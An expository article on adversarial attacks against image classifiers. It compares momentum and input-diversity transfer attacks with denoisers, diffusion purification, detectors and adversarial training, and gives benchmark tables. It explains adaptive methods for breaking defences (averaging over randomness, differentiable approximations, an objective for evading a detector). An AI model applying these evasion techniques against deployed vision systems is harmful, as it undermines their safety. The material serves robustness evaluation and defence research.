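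The same team built an attack that searches at each step for the shift, scaling and rotation that lower the loss most, then computes the next gradient on the image transformed that way. In effect, it attacks the best available defence instead of a random one. They report success rates about 12% higher than the previous best method on ordinary networks and 11% higher on adversarially trained ones.

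### The top defences of the 2017 competition

Xie and colleagues tested their attacks on the top three defences from a competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference, where MI-FGSM had won on the attacking side. The second-placed team, iyswim, used random resizing and padding. Anil Thomas, in third place, used several transformations, including JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming.

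The winning team, TsAIL, used a denoiser, a network that tries to remove the perturbation before classification. An ordinary denoiser learns to make the cleaned pixels match the original ones. Small differences remain, and the classifier's successive layers can amplify them until the label changes. TsAIL's high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) instead learns to reduce the difference inside the classifier. If $f_\ell$ is the output of one of the classifier's later layers, $x^{*}$ an adversarial version of $x$, and $d$ the denoiser, training lowers

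$$\big\| f_\ell(d(x^{*})) - f_\ell(x) \big\|_1 .$$

HGD is a denoiser trained on adversarial examples, so it could become specific to the attacks that produced them. Five of HGD's six inventors also worked on MI-FGSM.

The attacker computed examples for 5,000 images on eight networks at once, four ordinary and four adversarially trained. Each attack ran for ten steps, with a perturbation budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 chosen at random for each batch. DI-FGSM used a randomly transformed copy of the image with probability 0.4. The table gives attack success rates, and the last column is the average of the other three.

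| Attack | Denoiser (TsAIL) | Random resizing (iyswim) | Mixed transformations (Anil Thomas) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 14.0 | 35.6 | 30.9 | 26.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 14.9 | 45.7 | 46.6 | 35.7 |
| DI-FGSM | 22.7 | 58.4 | 48.0 | 43.0 |
| Combined | 20.0 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 51.4 |

Xie and colleagues' headline averages are 73.0% for the combined attack and 66.4% for MI-FGSM, a lead of 6.6 points. These averages cover three defences that the attacker could not see and three of the eight surrogate networks. Every attack fooled those three surrogates on more than 90% of the images. On the three unseen defences alone, the combined attack leads by 15.7 points.

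Resistance to I-FGSM did not carry over to the combined attack for either transformation-based defence. With random resizing, the classifier was correct on 64.4% of the images under I-FGSM but only 30.2% under the combined attack. The denoiser did much better, with 80.0% still classified correctly.

Input diversity uses the same operations as random resizing, and adding it to I-FGSM raised success most against that defence, by 22.8 percentage points, compared with 17.1 against the mixed transformations and 8.7 against the denoiser. Relative to I-FGSM's own success rates, however, the gains were similar, at 64%, 55% and 62%, so a perturbation that survives resizing seems to have a general advantage against defences that alter the image. The comparison is rough because Xie and colleagues don't report how many images each defence misclassified without an attack. Those errors raise all the success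 rates against a defence about equally, which distorts the relative gains more than the differences in percentage points.

The effect of momentum varied more. It raised I-FGSM's success by 15.7 points against the mixed transformations but by only 0.9 against the denoiser, where the combined attack did slightly worse than DI-FGSM alone. That drop may be due to chance, since Xie and colleagues' run of MI-FGSM differed from the competition's official results by 1.3 to 2.7 points, which they attribute to the random budgets.

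### Averaging over the randomness

An attacker who has the defended classifier's weights faces a different problem. Each time the attack program computes a gradient through a randomised defence, it gets the gradient for one random draw, while the finished example will meet another. The attack should therefore raise the average loss over all draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the program can estimate it from $k$ random draws at each step:

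$$\nabla_{x'}\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[J(\theta, t(x'), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_{x'} J(\theta, t(x'), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_{x'} J(\theta, t_i(x'), y).$$

This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

A small example shows why one draw is not enough. Suppose the gradient for a colour value is +3 in 30% of draws and −1 in the other 70%. The average is +0.2, so the attacker should raise the value. With one draw per step, the sign is negative 70% of the time, so I-FGSM will usually lower it. More steps make this worse, because I-FGSM discards the sizes of the gradients at every step. Averaging ten draws before taking the sign gives the right direction 62% of the time, and averaging 100 draws gives it 84% of the time.

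Xie and colleagues point out that DI-FGSM differs from EOT because it uses one draw per step. The combined attack is closer to EOT because it adds up gradients from different steps before taking the sign, but with a copy probability of 0.4, only about four of its ten gradients come from random copies. This partial averaging may have contributed to the rise from 58.4% to 69.8% against random resizing when Xie and colleagues added momentum. But momentum added even more against the mixed transformations, and it also helps against undefended networks, so we can't tell from this result how much the averaging matters.

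Full averaging has a much clearer effect. The inventors of random resizing had tested it with an attack computed on a small, fixed set of sizes and positions, which left Inception v3 correct on 32.8% of the images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible", but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner carried one out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by averaging gradients over the defence's random draws. With a budget of about 8, their attack reduced the accuracy to 0.0%. They also chose a random wrong label for each image, and the defended network gave that label every time. An attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten runs, so a lucky draw could not account for the result. The attackers knew the weights and the range of sizes and positions, but not which draw the defence would make.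 In their view, the earlier attack had overfitted its fixed set of draws, much as I-FGSM overfits a single surrogate.

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at one conference in 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that arises from the defence's design rather than during training. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The other two, whose claimed robustness they could not reduce, both used adversarial training.

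Stochastic activation pruning, another of the broken defences, randomly switches off units inside the network. Its inventors had tested it only with a single gradient step. When Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each, the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a budget of about 8.

Randomness is not the only obstacle to computing a useful gradient. Some programs, such as JPEG compression, contain rounding steps that have no useful gradient at all. The attacker can run the image forward through such a program as usual and pretend on the way back that it did nothing:

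$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The approximation is reasonable because a program that cleans an image has to return an image close to the original. Athalye and colleagues call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They used it, together with EOT where the program was random, against a set of transformations that included JPEG compression and rebuilding an image from small patches of clean images. The best versions were originally reported to have over 60% accuracy, but the strongest had 0% under the new attack.

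These white-box results establish that the defences' robust accuracy is zero or close to it, but they do not measure how well the defences resist transferred examples. Random resizing still protected about 30% of the images against the combined attack from eight surrogates. That protection depends on the attacker having no access to the classifier, so a defender should claim it only for that case.

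### Denoising and purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove random noise from images in many small steps, usually so that it can generate new pictures from pure noise. DiffPure uses one as a cleaning program. It first mixes the incoming image $x'$ with random noise $\eta$,

$$x_\tau = \sqrt{a_\tau}\; x' + \sqrt{1-a_\tau}\;\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

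and then lets the diffusion model remove the noise before the image goes to the classifier. The number $a_\tau$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. The noise is meant to drown the perturbation, and the model then restores a natural-looking picture. With too little noise, the perturbation survives, and with too much, the details that determine the label disappear. Unlike HGD's denoiser, the diffusion model needs no adversarial examples for its training, so it can't become specific to one attack in that way.

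In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues tested HGD, DiffPure and a network adversarially trained by Wong and colleagues' method, which uses single gradient steps from a random start. They computed adversarial examples for 1,000 ImageNet photographs on an undefended ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16. Their input-diversity attack builds on MI-FGSM, so it combines input diversity with momentum.

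Four later attacks put the results in perspective:

- TIM also builds on MI-FGSM but blurs the gradient before each step, which makes the perturbation smoother.
- VMI-FGSM corrects each gradient using the average gradient at random points nearby.
- GRA also averages over nearby points and penalises signs that flip from one step to the next.
- OPS computes gradients on many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image.

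The table gives attack success rates, with undefended Inception v3 for comparison.

| Attack | Inception v3, undefended | HGD | DiffPure | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 32.8 | 8.8 | 15.8 | 40.0 |
| I-FGSM | 17.7 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 37.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 | 40.6 |
| Combined | 57.1 | 42.0 | 19.9 | 41.4 |
| TIM | 38.9 | 25.4 | 32.3 | 41.7 |
| VMI-FGSM | 57.3 | 47.5 | 22.9 | 41.9 |
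| GRA | 81.9 | 73.6 | 41.3 | 49.7 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 60.9 |

The HGD denoiser's resistance to FGSM hardly carries over to stronger attacks. FGSM fools it on 8.8% of the photographs, MI-FGSM on about twice as many, and the combined attack on nearly five times as many. Its advantage over an undefended network also shrinks as attacks get stronger. It is fooled 27% as often as Inception v3 under FGSM, 48% as often under MI-FGSM, 74% under the combined attack, 90% under GRA and 99% under OPS. This comparison is rough because HGD may protect a different classifier. Momentum barely helped against HGD in the competition test, but here it triples I-FGSM's success rate, from 5.9% to 17.9%. The two tests used different surrogates and budgets.

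An attack's success against ordinary networks doesn't reliably predict its success against the denoiser, HGD, either. The benchmark includes attacks that train a network to produce perturbations instead of computing each one separately. One of them, ADA, fooled Inception v3 on 75.9% of the photographs but HGD on only 1.4%, so a test with ADA alone would make HGD look almost perfect. Another, LTP, fooled Inception v3 on 98.8% and HGD on 97.3%.

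The attacks rank differently against DiffPure. FGSM does better than MI-FGSM (15.8% to 13.3%), and TIM does better than the combined attack (32.3% to 19.9%), although TIM is much weaker than the combined attack on Inception v3. Added noise probably hides fine, irregular changes more easily than large or smooth ones. FGSM changes nearly every value by the full budget, and TIM's blurring makes neighbouring pixels change together, so more of both perturbations may survive. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their results show that MI-FGSM and the combined attack are poor stand-ins for transfer attacks in general against a purifier.

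### Ordinary mistakes in the success rates

The adversarially trained network has the highest success rate in the table under four of the eight attacks (FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and TIM), yet the choice of attack affects it least. From I-FGSM to VMI-FGSM, its rate rises by only 2.2 points, while Inception v3's rises by 39.6. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, including those the target would have misclassified without any attack. Let $c$ be the target's error on clean images and $s$ the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. If an attack never corrects a mistake, the reported rate is

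$$r = c + (1-c)\,s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{r-c}{1-c}.$$

Under the same assumption, the clean error $c$ can't exceed the lowest rate that any untargeted attack achieved in the benchmark, which is 1.4% for HGD, 8.4% for DiffPure and 38.4% for the adversarially trained network. Putting these limits into the formula gives the smallest possible value of $s$.

| Target | Highest possible clean error | Smallest $s$: FGSM | MI-FGSM | Combined | VMI-FGSM | GRA |
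|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 1.4 | 7.5 | 16.7 | 41.2 | 46.8 | 73.2 |
| DiffPure | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 35.9 |
| Adversarially trained | 38.4 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 18.3 |

The correction barely changes the results for HGD, so its high rates under the stronger attacks are real failures of the defence. The correction matters much more for the adversarially trained network. MI-FGSM may have fooled that network on as few as 3.6% of the photographs the network would otherwise have classified correctly.

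These are lower limits, and the true clean error could be smaller, but a much smaller one would mean that attacks as different as I-FGSM and VMI-FGSM happened to fool almost the same large number of photographs. Adversarially trained ImageNet networks also tend to make many ordinary mistakes. The one that Sitawarin and colleagues compared with PubDef misclassified 37.0% of unaltered images. So most of the flat 40% is probably ordinary error, and the network's resistance to FGSM carries over to MI-FGSM and the combined attack with little loss.

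The correction can change which defence looks better. Under GRA, DiffPure makes fewer mistakes in total than the adversarially trained network, 41.3% compared with 49.7%. But if both clean errors are near their limits, GRA causes new errors on about 33% of all the photographs with DiffPure, compared with 11% with the adversarially trained network. Judging whether robustness carries over requires the number of new errors, although the total is the right figure for choosing a classifier.

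### What an attacker could do to a denoiser or purifier

The benchmark's attacks are computed without using any information about the program that cleans the input before it reaches the classifier. HGD's denoiser is a neural network, so a white-box attacker can compute gradients through the denoiser and the classifier together. Athalye and colleagues note that this is often enough for an attack to succeed when the cleaning program is smooth and differentiable.

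DiffPure is harder to attack in this way because it adds random noise and then runs a large network many times in succession. Athalye and colleagues describe three sources of obfuscated gradients, including randomness and long chains of computation. An adaptive attack on DiffPure should therefore average over the noise and either compute gradients through the whole chain or approximate them. A low success rate for transferred examples is weak evidence of robustness until such an attack has failed.

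Results for older purifiers give reason for caution. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its inventors thought a direct attack impractical because it would require too much computation and the gradients would vanish over so many steps. Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem with BPDA and reduced the accuracy to 9%. Accuracy also fell below 10% in the tests by Uesato and colleagues. An adversarially trained network was no more robust with PixelDefend in front of it than without it.

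They also found a more basic problem with Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest image that a generator network can produce. Some of the generator's images are adversarial examples. A perfect purifier would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would then mislabel it. Their practical attack succeeded only 45% of the time, mainly because Defense-GAN's search for the closest image is imperfect. A diffusion model could have the same problem, since restoring a natural-looking picture helps only if the classifier correctly labels natural-looking pictures near the original.

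### Detectors

A detector estimates whether someone has altered an image, rather than trying to repair it. The system can then refuse to classify an image that seems altered. An attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector with the same image. Most detectors learn from examples of particular attacks, so they may not recognise others.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, tested this on photographs of faces. Their detector builds on CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images to give matching images and texts similar representations. They kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained two small additions, one that adjusts the image representation and one that adjusts the text descriptions of "clean" and "adversarial". The detector assigns an image to the description it matches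 better. They hoped that CLIP already represents natural images well enough for any perturbation to stand out.

They trained the detector on one attack at a time and tested it on that attack and seven others. The eight attacks included TI-FGSM, the gradient-blurring method that the 2026 benchmark lists as TIM, and TIPIM, which hides a person's identity from face-recognition systems. The table shows some of the results as macro-F1 scores, which weight performance on clean and adversarial images equally. A perfect detector would score 100.

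| Trained on | FGSM | MI-FGSM | DI-FGSM | TI-FGSM | TIPIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 94.4 | 84.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.0 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 97.0 | 89.0 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.1 | 99.5 | 98.3 | 95.5 | 86.0 |
| DI-FGSM | 99.0 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 94.1 |
| TIPIM | 95.8 | 93.6 | 91.9 | 97.5 | 98.1 |

A detector trained on FGSM detects MI-FGSM almost as well and loses only 1.5 points on DI-FGSM. It does worse on TI-FGSM and much worse on TIPIM. Its accuracy on TIPIM was still 94.5%, but its macro-F1 was ten points lower, so accuracy understates the decline. The gap implies that one class was far larger than the other in the test, in which case the detector could misclassify much of the smaller class and still have high accuracy.

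Among detectors trained on other attacks in the table, the one trained on DI-FGSM was best at detecting TIPIM, but the detector trained on TIPIM did worst on DI-FGSM. Scores on TI-FGSM may be lower because it blurs the gradient, which produces less fine, high-frequency noise. Zhang and colleagues say that their addition to the image representation responds to this noise.

The results also depend on the size of the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues used budgets of 5 and 10, and the FGSM-trained detector's score on TIPIM rose from 84.4 in their first set of results to 98.8 in their second, while its score on TI-FGSM stayed at about 94. A detector's weakness at one budget may therefore disappear at another, so testing at a single budget is not enough to establish which attacks it misses.

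All eight attacks aim to fool a classifier, and Zhang and colleagues report no adaptive attack that also tries to pass the detector. If $D(x')$ is the detector's score for "adversarial", an attacker could maximise

$$J(\theta, x', y) - \lambda\, D(x')$$

within the budget, with $\lambda$ setting how much weight to give to avoiding detection. CLIP and the two additions are differentiable, so I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM can all climb this objective. The high scores show that the detector recognises perturbations made without regard to it, which is a narrower claim than the "universal" detection in the paper's title.

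An earlier detector used local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure based on an input's distances to its neighbours. Its inventors had tried an adaptive attack on it without success, but it failed even against an attack that ignored it. Athalye and colleagues computed adversarial examples on the original classifier alone and found that the detector could not detect those that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence.

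## Adversarial training with multi-step attacks

For most of the defences above, whether resistance to one attack carries over to another can only be tested by experiment. For adversarial training with PGD, Mądry and colleagues also give a general argument. They argue that a network trained against PGD should resist every gradient-based attack within the same perturbation budget. MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM are both such attacks, although neither appears in their experiments.

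### The argument for PGD

If the loss is low for every allowed version of an image, no attack within the budget can fool the network on that image. For the usual loss, cross-entropy, one can say how low is low enough. Cross-entropy is $J = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A label with more than half the probability always wins, so the network is certain to classify every allowed version correctly if

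$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,x',y) \;<\; \log 2 \approx 0.69 .$$

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the defender relies on PGD to approximate it. A deep network's loss has many local maxima, points where every small change to the image lowers the loss, and PGD might stop at one well below the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from many random points around the same image. The loss rose quickly and levelled off at similar values each time. For five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used 100,000 starting points per image, and the final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers.

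The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the loss dipped along the line between any two end points. The region therefore seems to contain many separate maxima of nearly equal height.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjecture that an attack that uses only gradients will not find much higher maxima than PGD does. If $P(x)$ is the loss that PGD reaches and $x_A$ is the image that another gradient attack returns, the conjecture is that

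$$J(\theta, x_A, y) \;\le\; P(x) + \eta$$

for some small $\eta$. If training brings $P(x)$ below $\log 2 - \eta$, the other attack must fail as well. Most of the steps in this argument rest on experiments:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If the loss is low for every allowed image, every attack within the budget fails | True by definition |
| PGD reaches about the same loss from almost any starting point | Experiments on a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images |
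| Other gradient attacks find little more | Conjecture, backed by tests with a few attacks |
| Training lowers the loss that PGD reaches | Experiments; depends on the size of the network |

The experiment with 100,000 starting points is strong evidence about PGD itself. If none of them led to a much higher loss, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.003% of all starting points around that image do. But an attack that moves differently might reach a maximum that PGD almost never finds from a random start. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated higher maxima may exist, and they liken their assumption to one in modern cryptography, which only considers attackers with limited computing power.

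Similar losses across PGD runs also don't prove that the gradients are informative. On a network with masked gradients, every run could end at a similarly low loss even though adversarial examples exist. An attack that uses no gradients is a better check for gradient masking.

PGD training can also fail. When Mądry and colleagues used it on very small MNIST networks, the networks learned to give every image the same label, although they learned the task normally without attacks. Larger networks avoided this but lost accuracy on unaltered images. A wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of these images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. Its accuracy under PGD was below 50%, so the argument implies resistance to other attacks on fewer than half of the test images.

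### Applying it to MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM

The conjecture applies directly to MI-FGSM because, like PGD, it computes its gradients at images within the budget. The two attacks differ in how they combine those gradients. In white-box tests by Vivek and colleagues, MI-FGSM fooled a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network on fewer images than PGD did, which agrees with the prediction. MI-FGSM may still have fooled the network on some images that PGD missed, but the totals don't show whether it did.

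The evidence is less direct for DI-FGSM. Its final image lies within the budget, but it computes many of its gradients on resized and padded copies, which lie outside the region that Mądry and colleagues explored. There is little reason to expect it to succeed more often than PGD when the attacker has the target's weights, because using random copies slightly reduced I-FGSM's white-box success on undefended networks.

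The target's robust accuracy limits the damage from attacks computed on a surrogate, but these attacks can do much less damage than that limit allows. Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network classified 50.0% of images correctly under seven-step PGD computed with its own weights. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attack was computed on a separately trained copy of the defended network, and 86.0% when it was computed on an undefended network of the same design. An evaluator who had only the undefended surrogate would have concluded that the attack had almost no effect.

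A newer defence shows why the choice of surrogate matters when judging whether resistance to PGD carries over. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) protects DINOv2, a publicly available vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of vectors called tokens. The defence leaves the network's weights unchanged and adds ten secret tokens to the sequence, trained so that an attacked image produces nearly the same internal features as the original. Training uses only PGD examples, with ε = 8. On ImageNet, the large version of the network then classified 62.9% of images correctly under PGD and 60.1% under AutoAttack, the fixed set of attacks used by RobustBench. Without the tokens, it classified less than 2% correctly under either.

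The defence may carry over less well than the loss of 2.8 points suggests, because Pulfer and colleagues computed both attacks on the network without its tokens. They call the attacks white-box because the attacker knows all the original weights, but the attacker is in effect using an undefended surrogate. Training new tokens takes only about 200 steps, and they acknowledge that an attacker might train some and use them to build a stronger attack.

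### Thirteen black-box attacks on ImageNet defences

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested adversarially trained networks against a much wider range of black-box attacks. They argue that researchers usually test such attacks with large perturbation budgets on weak or undefended networks, which makes the attacks look more dangerous than they are. They therefore used the RobustBench budget for ImageNet, ε = 4 (4/255 for pixel values from 0 to 1), which is a quarter of the usual budget for transfer attacks.

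Nine of their 13 attacks rely on transfer alone. Besides MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM, these are:

- TI-FGSM, which blurs the gradient
- VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM, which correct each gradient using others computed nearby
- Admix, which mixes parts of other photographs into the image
- UAP, which uses one perturbation for all images
- Ghost Networks, which randomly alters the surrogate's connections
- LGV, which trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects the resulting versions

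The other four attacks send queries to the target. Square changes random square patches and uses the target's output scores to decide which changes to keep. SignFlip needs only the predicted label. BASES uses the target's responses to adjust how much weight it gives each of ten surrogates. TREMBA uses four surrogates to learn a smaller space of perturbations to search.

Djilani and colleagues first compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one that Salman and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2020. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs. For the nine transfer attacks, they used a single undefended surrogate, a WideResNet-50-2. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's prediction, so the network's mistakes on unaltered images don't inflate the success rates. All the attacks except UAP and SignFlip succeeded on more than 40% of the images against the ordinary network, but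 no attack reached 17% against the defended one.

Their most striking example is LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, whose success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% "under a 2020 defense". The two figures probably come from different architectures, because the 87.39% is for an undefended ResNet-50 and the only network with simple adversarial training in that part of the study was a smaller ResNet-18. When both networks are ResNet-50, the drop is nearly the same, from 90.11% to 2.92%.

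The next table gives success rates on seven of the defended networks. The first three had ordinary adversarial training. The other four are larger and also had extensive pre-training and data augmentation. For comparison, the table includes AutoAttack, which has access to the weights.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-L | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
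| MI-FGSM | 1.28 | 1.68 | 1.34 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| DI-FGSM | 1.41 | 2.20 | 1.99 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| LGV | 2.27 | 2.92 | 2.58 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| TREMBA | 4.06 | 3.56 | 3.22 | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| Square | 20.58 | 16.05 | 15.09 | 8.90 | 8.71 | 8.56 | 8.65 |
| AutoAttack | 50.53 | 43.84 | 42.87 | 28.01 | 27.14 | 25.95 | 25.98 |

Adversarial training works against transferred momentum and input-diversity examples. Each attack succeeded on over 40% of the images against the undefended ResNet-50, and adversarial training prevented at least 94% of those successes. Input diversity was slightly more effective than momentum against every network in the table, but neither attack reached a 3% success rate against any of them.

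The same rates show that MI-FGSM transferred from an ordinary surrogate is a very poor measure of robust accuracy. On the defended ResNet-50, it changed the prediction for about 84 of the 5,000 photographs, while AutoAttack changed about 2,190. An evaluator using only the transferred attack would have missed about 96% of the images known to be vulnerable.

Square's results help rule out severe gradient masking. Square uses no gradients, so on a network with badly masked gradients it should do at least as well as the gradient attacks. AutoAttack includes a version of Square, but AutoAttack's success rate on ResNet-50 is so much higher than Square's that its gradient attacks must have found most of the errors. The gradients of these networks are therefore still useful to an attacker, as the argument for PGD requires.

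### White-box robustness as a guide to black-box robustness

Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. Of the nine defended networks they tested, those that did better under AutoAttack generally also did better against black-box attacks, though the trend levelled off among the best four. The two groups of networks in the table show the same pattern, since AutoAttack and MI-FGSM were both much less successful against the larger, more heavily trained networks.

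The trend is weaker within each group. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, AutoAttack's success rate fell by almost seven points, but the success rates of MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM rose slightly. White-box robustness limits how many images a transferred attack can fool, but it doesn't determine how many of those images an attack built on a particular surrogate will fool. Which of two networks is more robust to transferred attacks can therefore depend on the attack.

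One defence, which combines the outputs of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one, ranked second under AutoAttack among the networks tested. But MI-FGSM, DI-FGSM and five other attacks succeeded more often against it than against networks with simple adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network makes it vulnerable, since examples computed on an ordinary surrogate transfer well to ordinary networks. They did not test the two components separately.

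### Robust surrogates

The attacker can also download a defended network and use it as the surrogate. Djilani and colleagues replaced the ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2 and, for attacks that use several surrogates, added a defended Swin-B. This raised success rates against defended targets by an average, across attacks and targets, of 6.49 percentage points according to their introduction, or 6.42 according to their detailed results.

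That gain is large relative to starting rates of around 1%. On Swin-L, Ghost Networks rose from 0.53% to 8.16% and BASES from 1.26% to 12.55%. Every attack except LGV and UAP gained at least two percentage points against every kind of defence. Djilani and colleagues suspect that LGV's extra training at a high learning rate destroys the surrogate's robustness before the attack begins.

Robust surrogates had the opposite effect on undefended targets, lowering success rates by 35.19 points on average. Adversarially trained networks seem to share weaknesses that ordinary networks don't have. To examine this, Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The gradients of defended targets were more similar to those of defended surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different.

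This agrees with Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, in which a defended copy was a far better surrogate than an undefended network. The low rates for MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM in the table therefore hold only if the attacker doesn't use a defended surrogate. Even so, 12.55% on Swin-L is less than half of AutoAttack's 25.98%, so better surrogates closed only part of the gap to a white-box attack.

### Stronger attacks and larger budgets

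A common objection to PGD training is that reported accuracy keeps falling as attacks improve. The original paper already contains an example. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network with PGD, allowing changes of up to 0.3 of the pixel range, and then attacked it with increasing effort:

| White-box attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6 |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8 |
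| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3 |

Using 20 starts instead of one fooled the network on a further 2.8% of the test images, even though PGD reaches about the same loss from every start. Both results can hold because accuracy depends on whether the loss crosses a threshold. Suppose that one run on an image reaches a loss of 0.60, which leaves the correct label with 55% of the probability. Another run reaches 0.70, which leaves it with just under 50%, and the network may now choose a different label. A difference too small to stand out in a plot of losses can therefore turn a correct answer into an error.

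This objection weakens the argument for PGD but does not refute it. Additional effort lowered accuracy by about six points in all, and PGD with the loss function from Carlini and Wagner's attack was weaker than plain PGD on MNIST and within a point of it on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on FGSM, by contrast, can go from nearly perfect accuracy to zero when the attack changes. A PGD-trained network's accuracy against PGD is therefore a reasonable guide to its accuracy against MI-FGSM, although a stronger attack is likely to lower it by some points.

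Another objection is that the robustness disappears when the attacker may make larger changes. Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy was at least as high at smaller budgets as at the one used in training, but on MNIST it dropped sharply soon after the budget exceeded 0.3. This doesn't refute the original claim, which covered only changes of up to 0.3, but it shows that robustness within that limit doesn't imply robustness to larger changes.

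Attacks transferred from ordinary surrogates gain less from a larger budget. In one of Djilani and colleagues' experiments, MI-FGSM succeeded on 88.79% of images against the undefended ResNet-50 and 10.52% against a defended network, while DI-FGSM succeeded on 94.55% and 12.11%. They don't state the budget for these figures, but it must be well above ε = 4, where the same attacks stayed below 3%. Using five times as many steps raised the rates on the defended network only to 12.67% and 14.38%. At ε = 16, only Square, SignFlip and TREMBA exceeded 20% against simple adversarial training. All three query the target, so information about the target helped the attacker more at this budget than a better way of accumulating gradients.

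### From one norm to another

All of these results limit the largest change to any one value, which mathematicians call the L∞ norm of the perturbation. A limit on the L2 norm instead allows a large change to a few values or a small change to many. For a perturbation $\delta$ of an image with $n$ values, the two norms satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

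These inequalities show how much robustness must carry over for purely geometric reasons. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55. The usual L∞ budget of ε = 8 on the 0 to 255 scale is 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Robustness to every L∞ change of that size implies robustness to L2 changes of up to 0.031, but a common L2 test allows 1.0, about 32 times as much. Robustness to every L2 change of up to 1.0 implies robustness to L∞ changes of up to 0.018, or 4.6 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is more than half of the usual budget.

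Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, compared defences under both limits, using AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 classifier. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly. Perceptual training is a 2021 method by Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, described below, and TNP is Lin and colleagues' purifier.

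| Defence | No attack | L∞, ε = 8 | L2, limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training with an L∞ limit | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 |
| Adversarial training with an L2 limit | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 |
| TNP | 88.3 | 73.2 | 67.0 |

When the norm changes, the L∞-trained network's accuracy falls by almost 30 points, from 49.0% to 19.2%, while the L2-trained network's falls by about eight. This difference arises at least partly because the L2 limit covers more of the L∞ region than the reverse. The L∞-trained network still does much better than an undefended one under L2 attack, so some robustness carries over beyond what the inequalities guarantee, but its accuracy under L∞ attack is not enough to predict how much.

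Mądry and colleagues had found more encouraging results on MNIST, where their L∞-trained network kept good accuracy under L2 changes large enough to confuse a person. They tested this only with PGD. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* later reported gradient masking in MNIST networks trained against several norms, which makes an L2 result from a single gradient attack less convincing.

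Robustness can transfer less well when an attack makes changes that neither norm describes well. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* tested 32 attacks of five types on networks trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It found that training against elastic deformation can reduce resistance to other changes, and it recommends testing each type at many sizes. At a single size, an attack may be too weak to fool any network or strong enough to fool them all, and then the comparison can't show whether robustness transferred.

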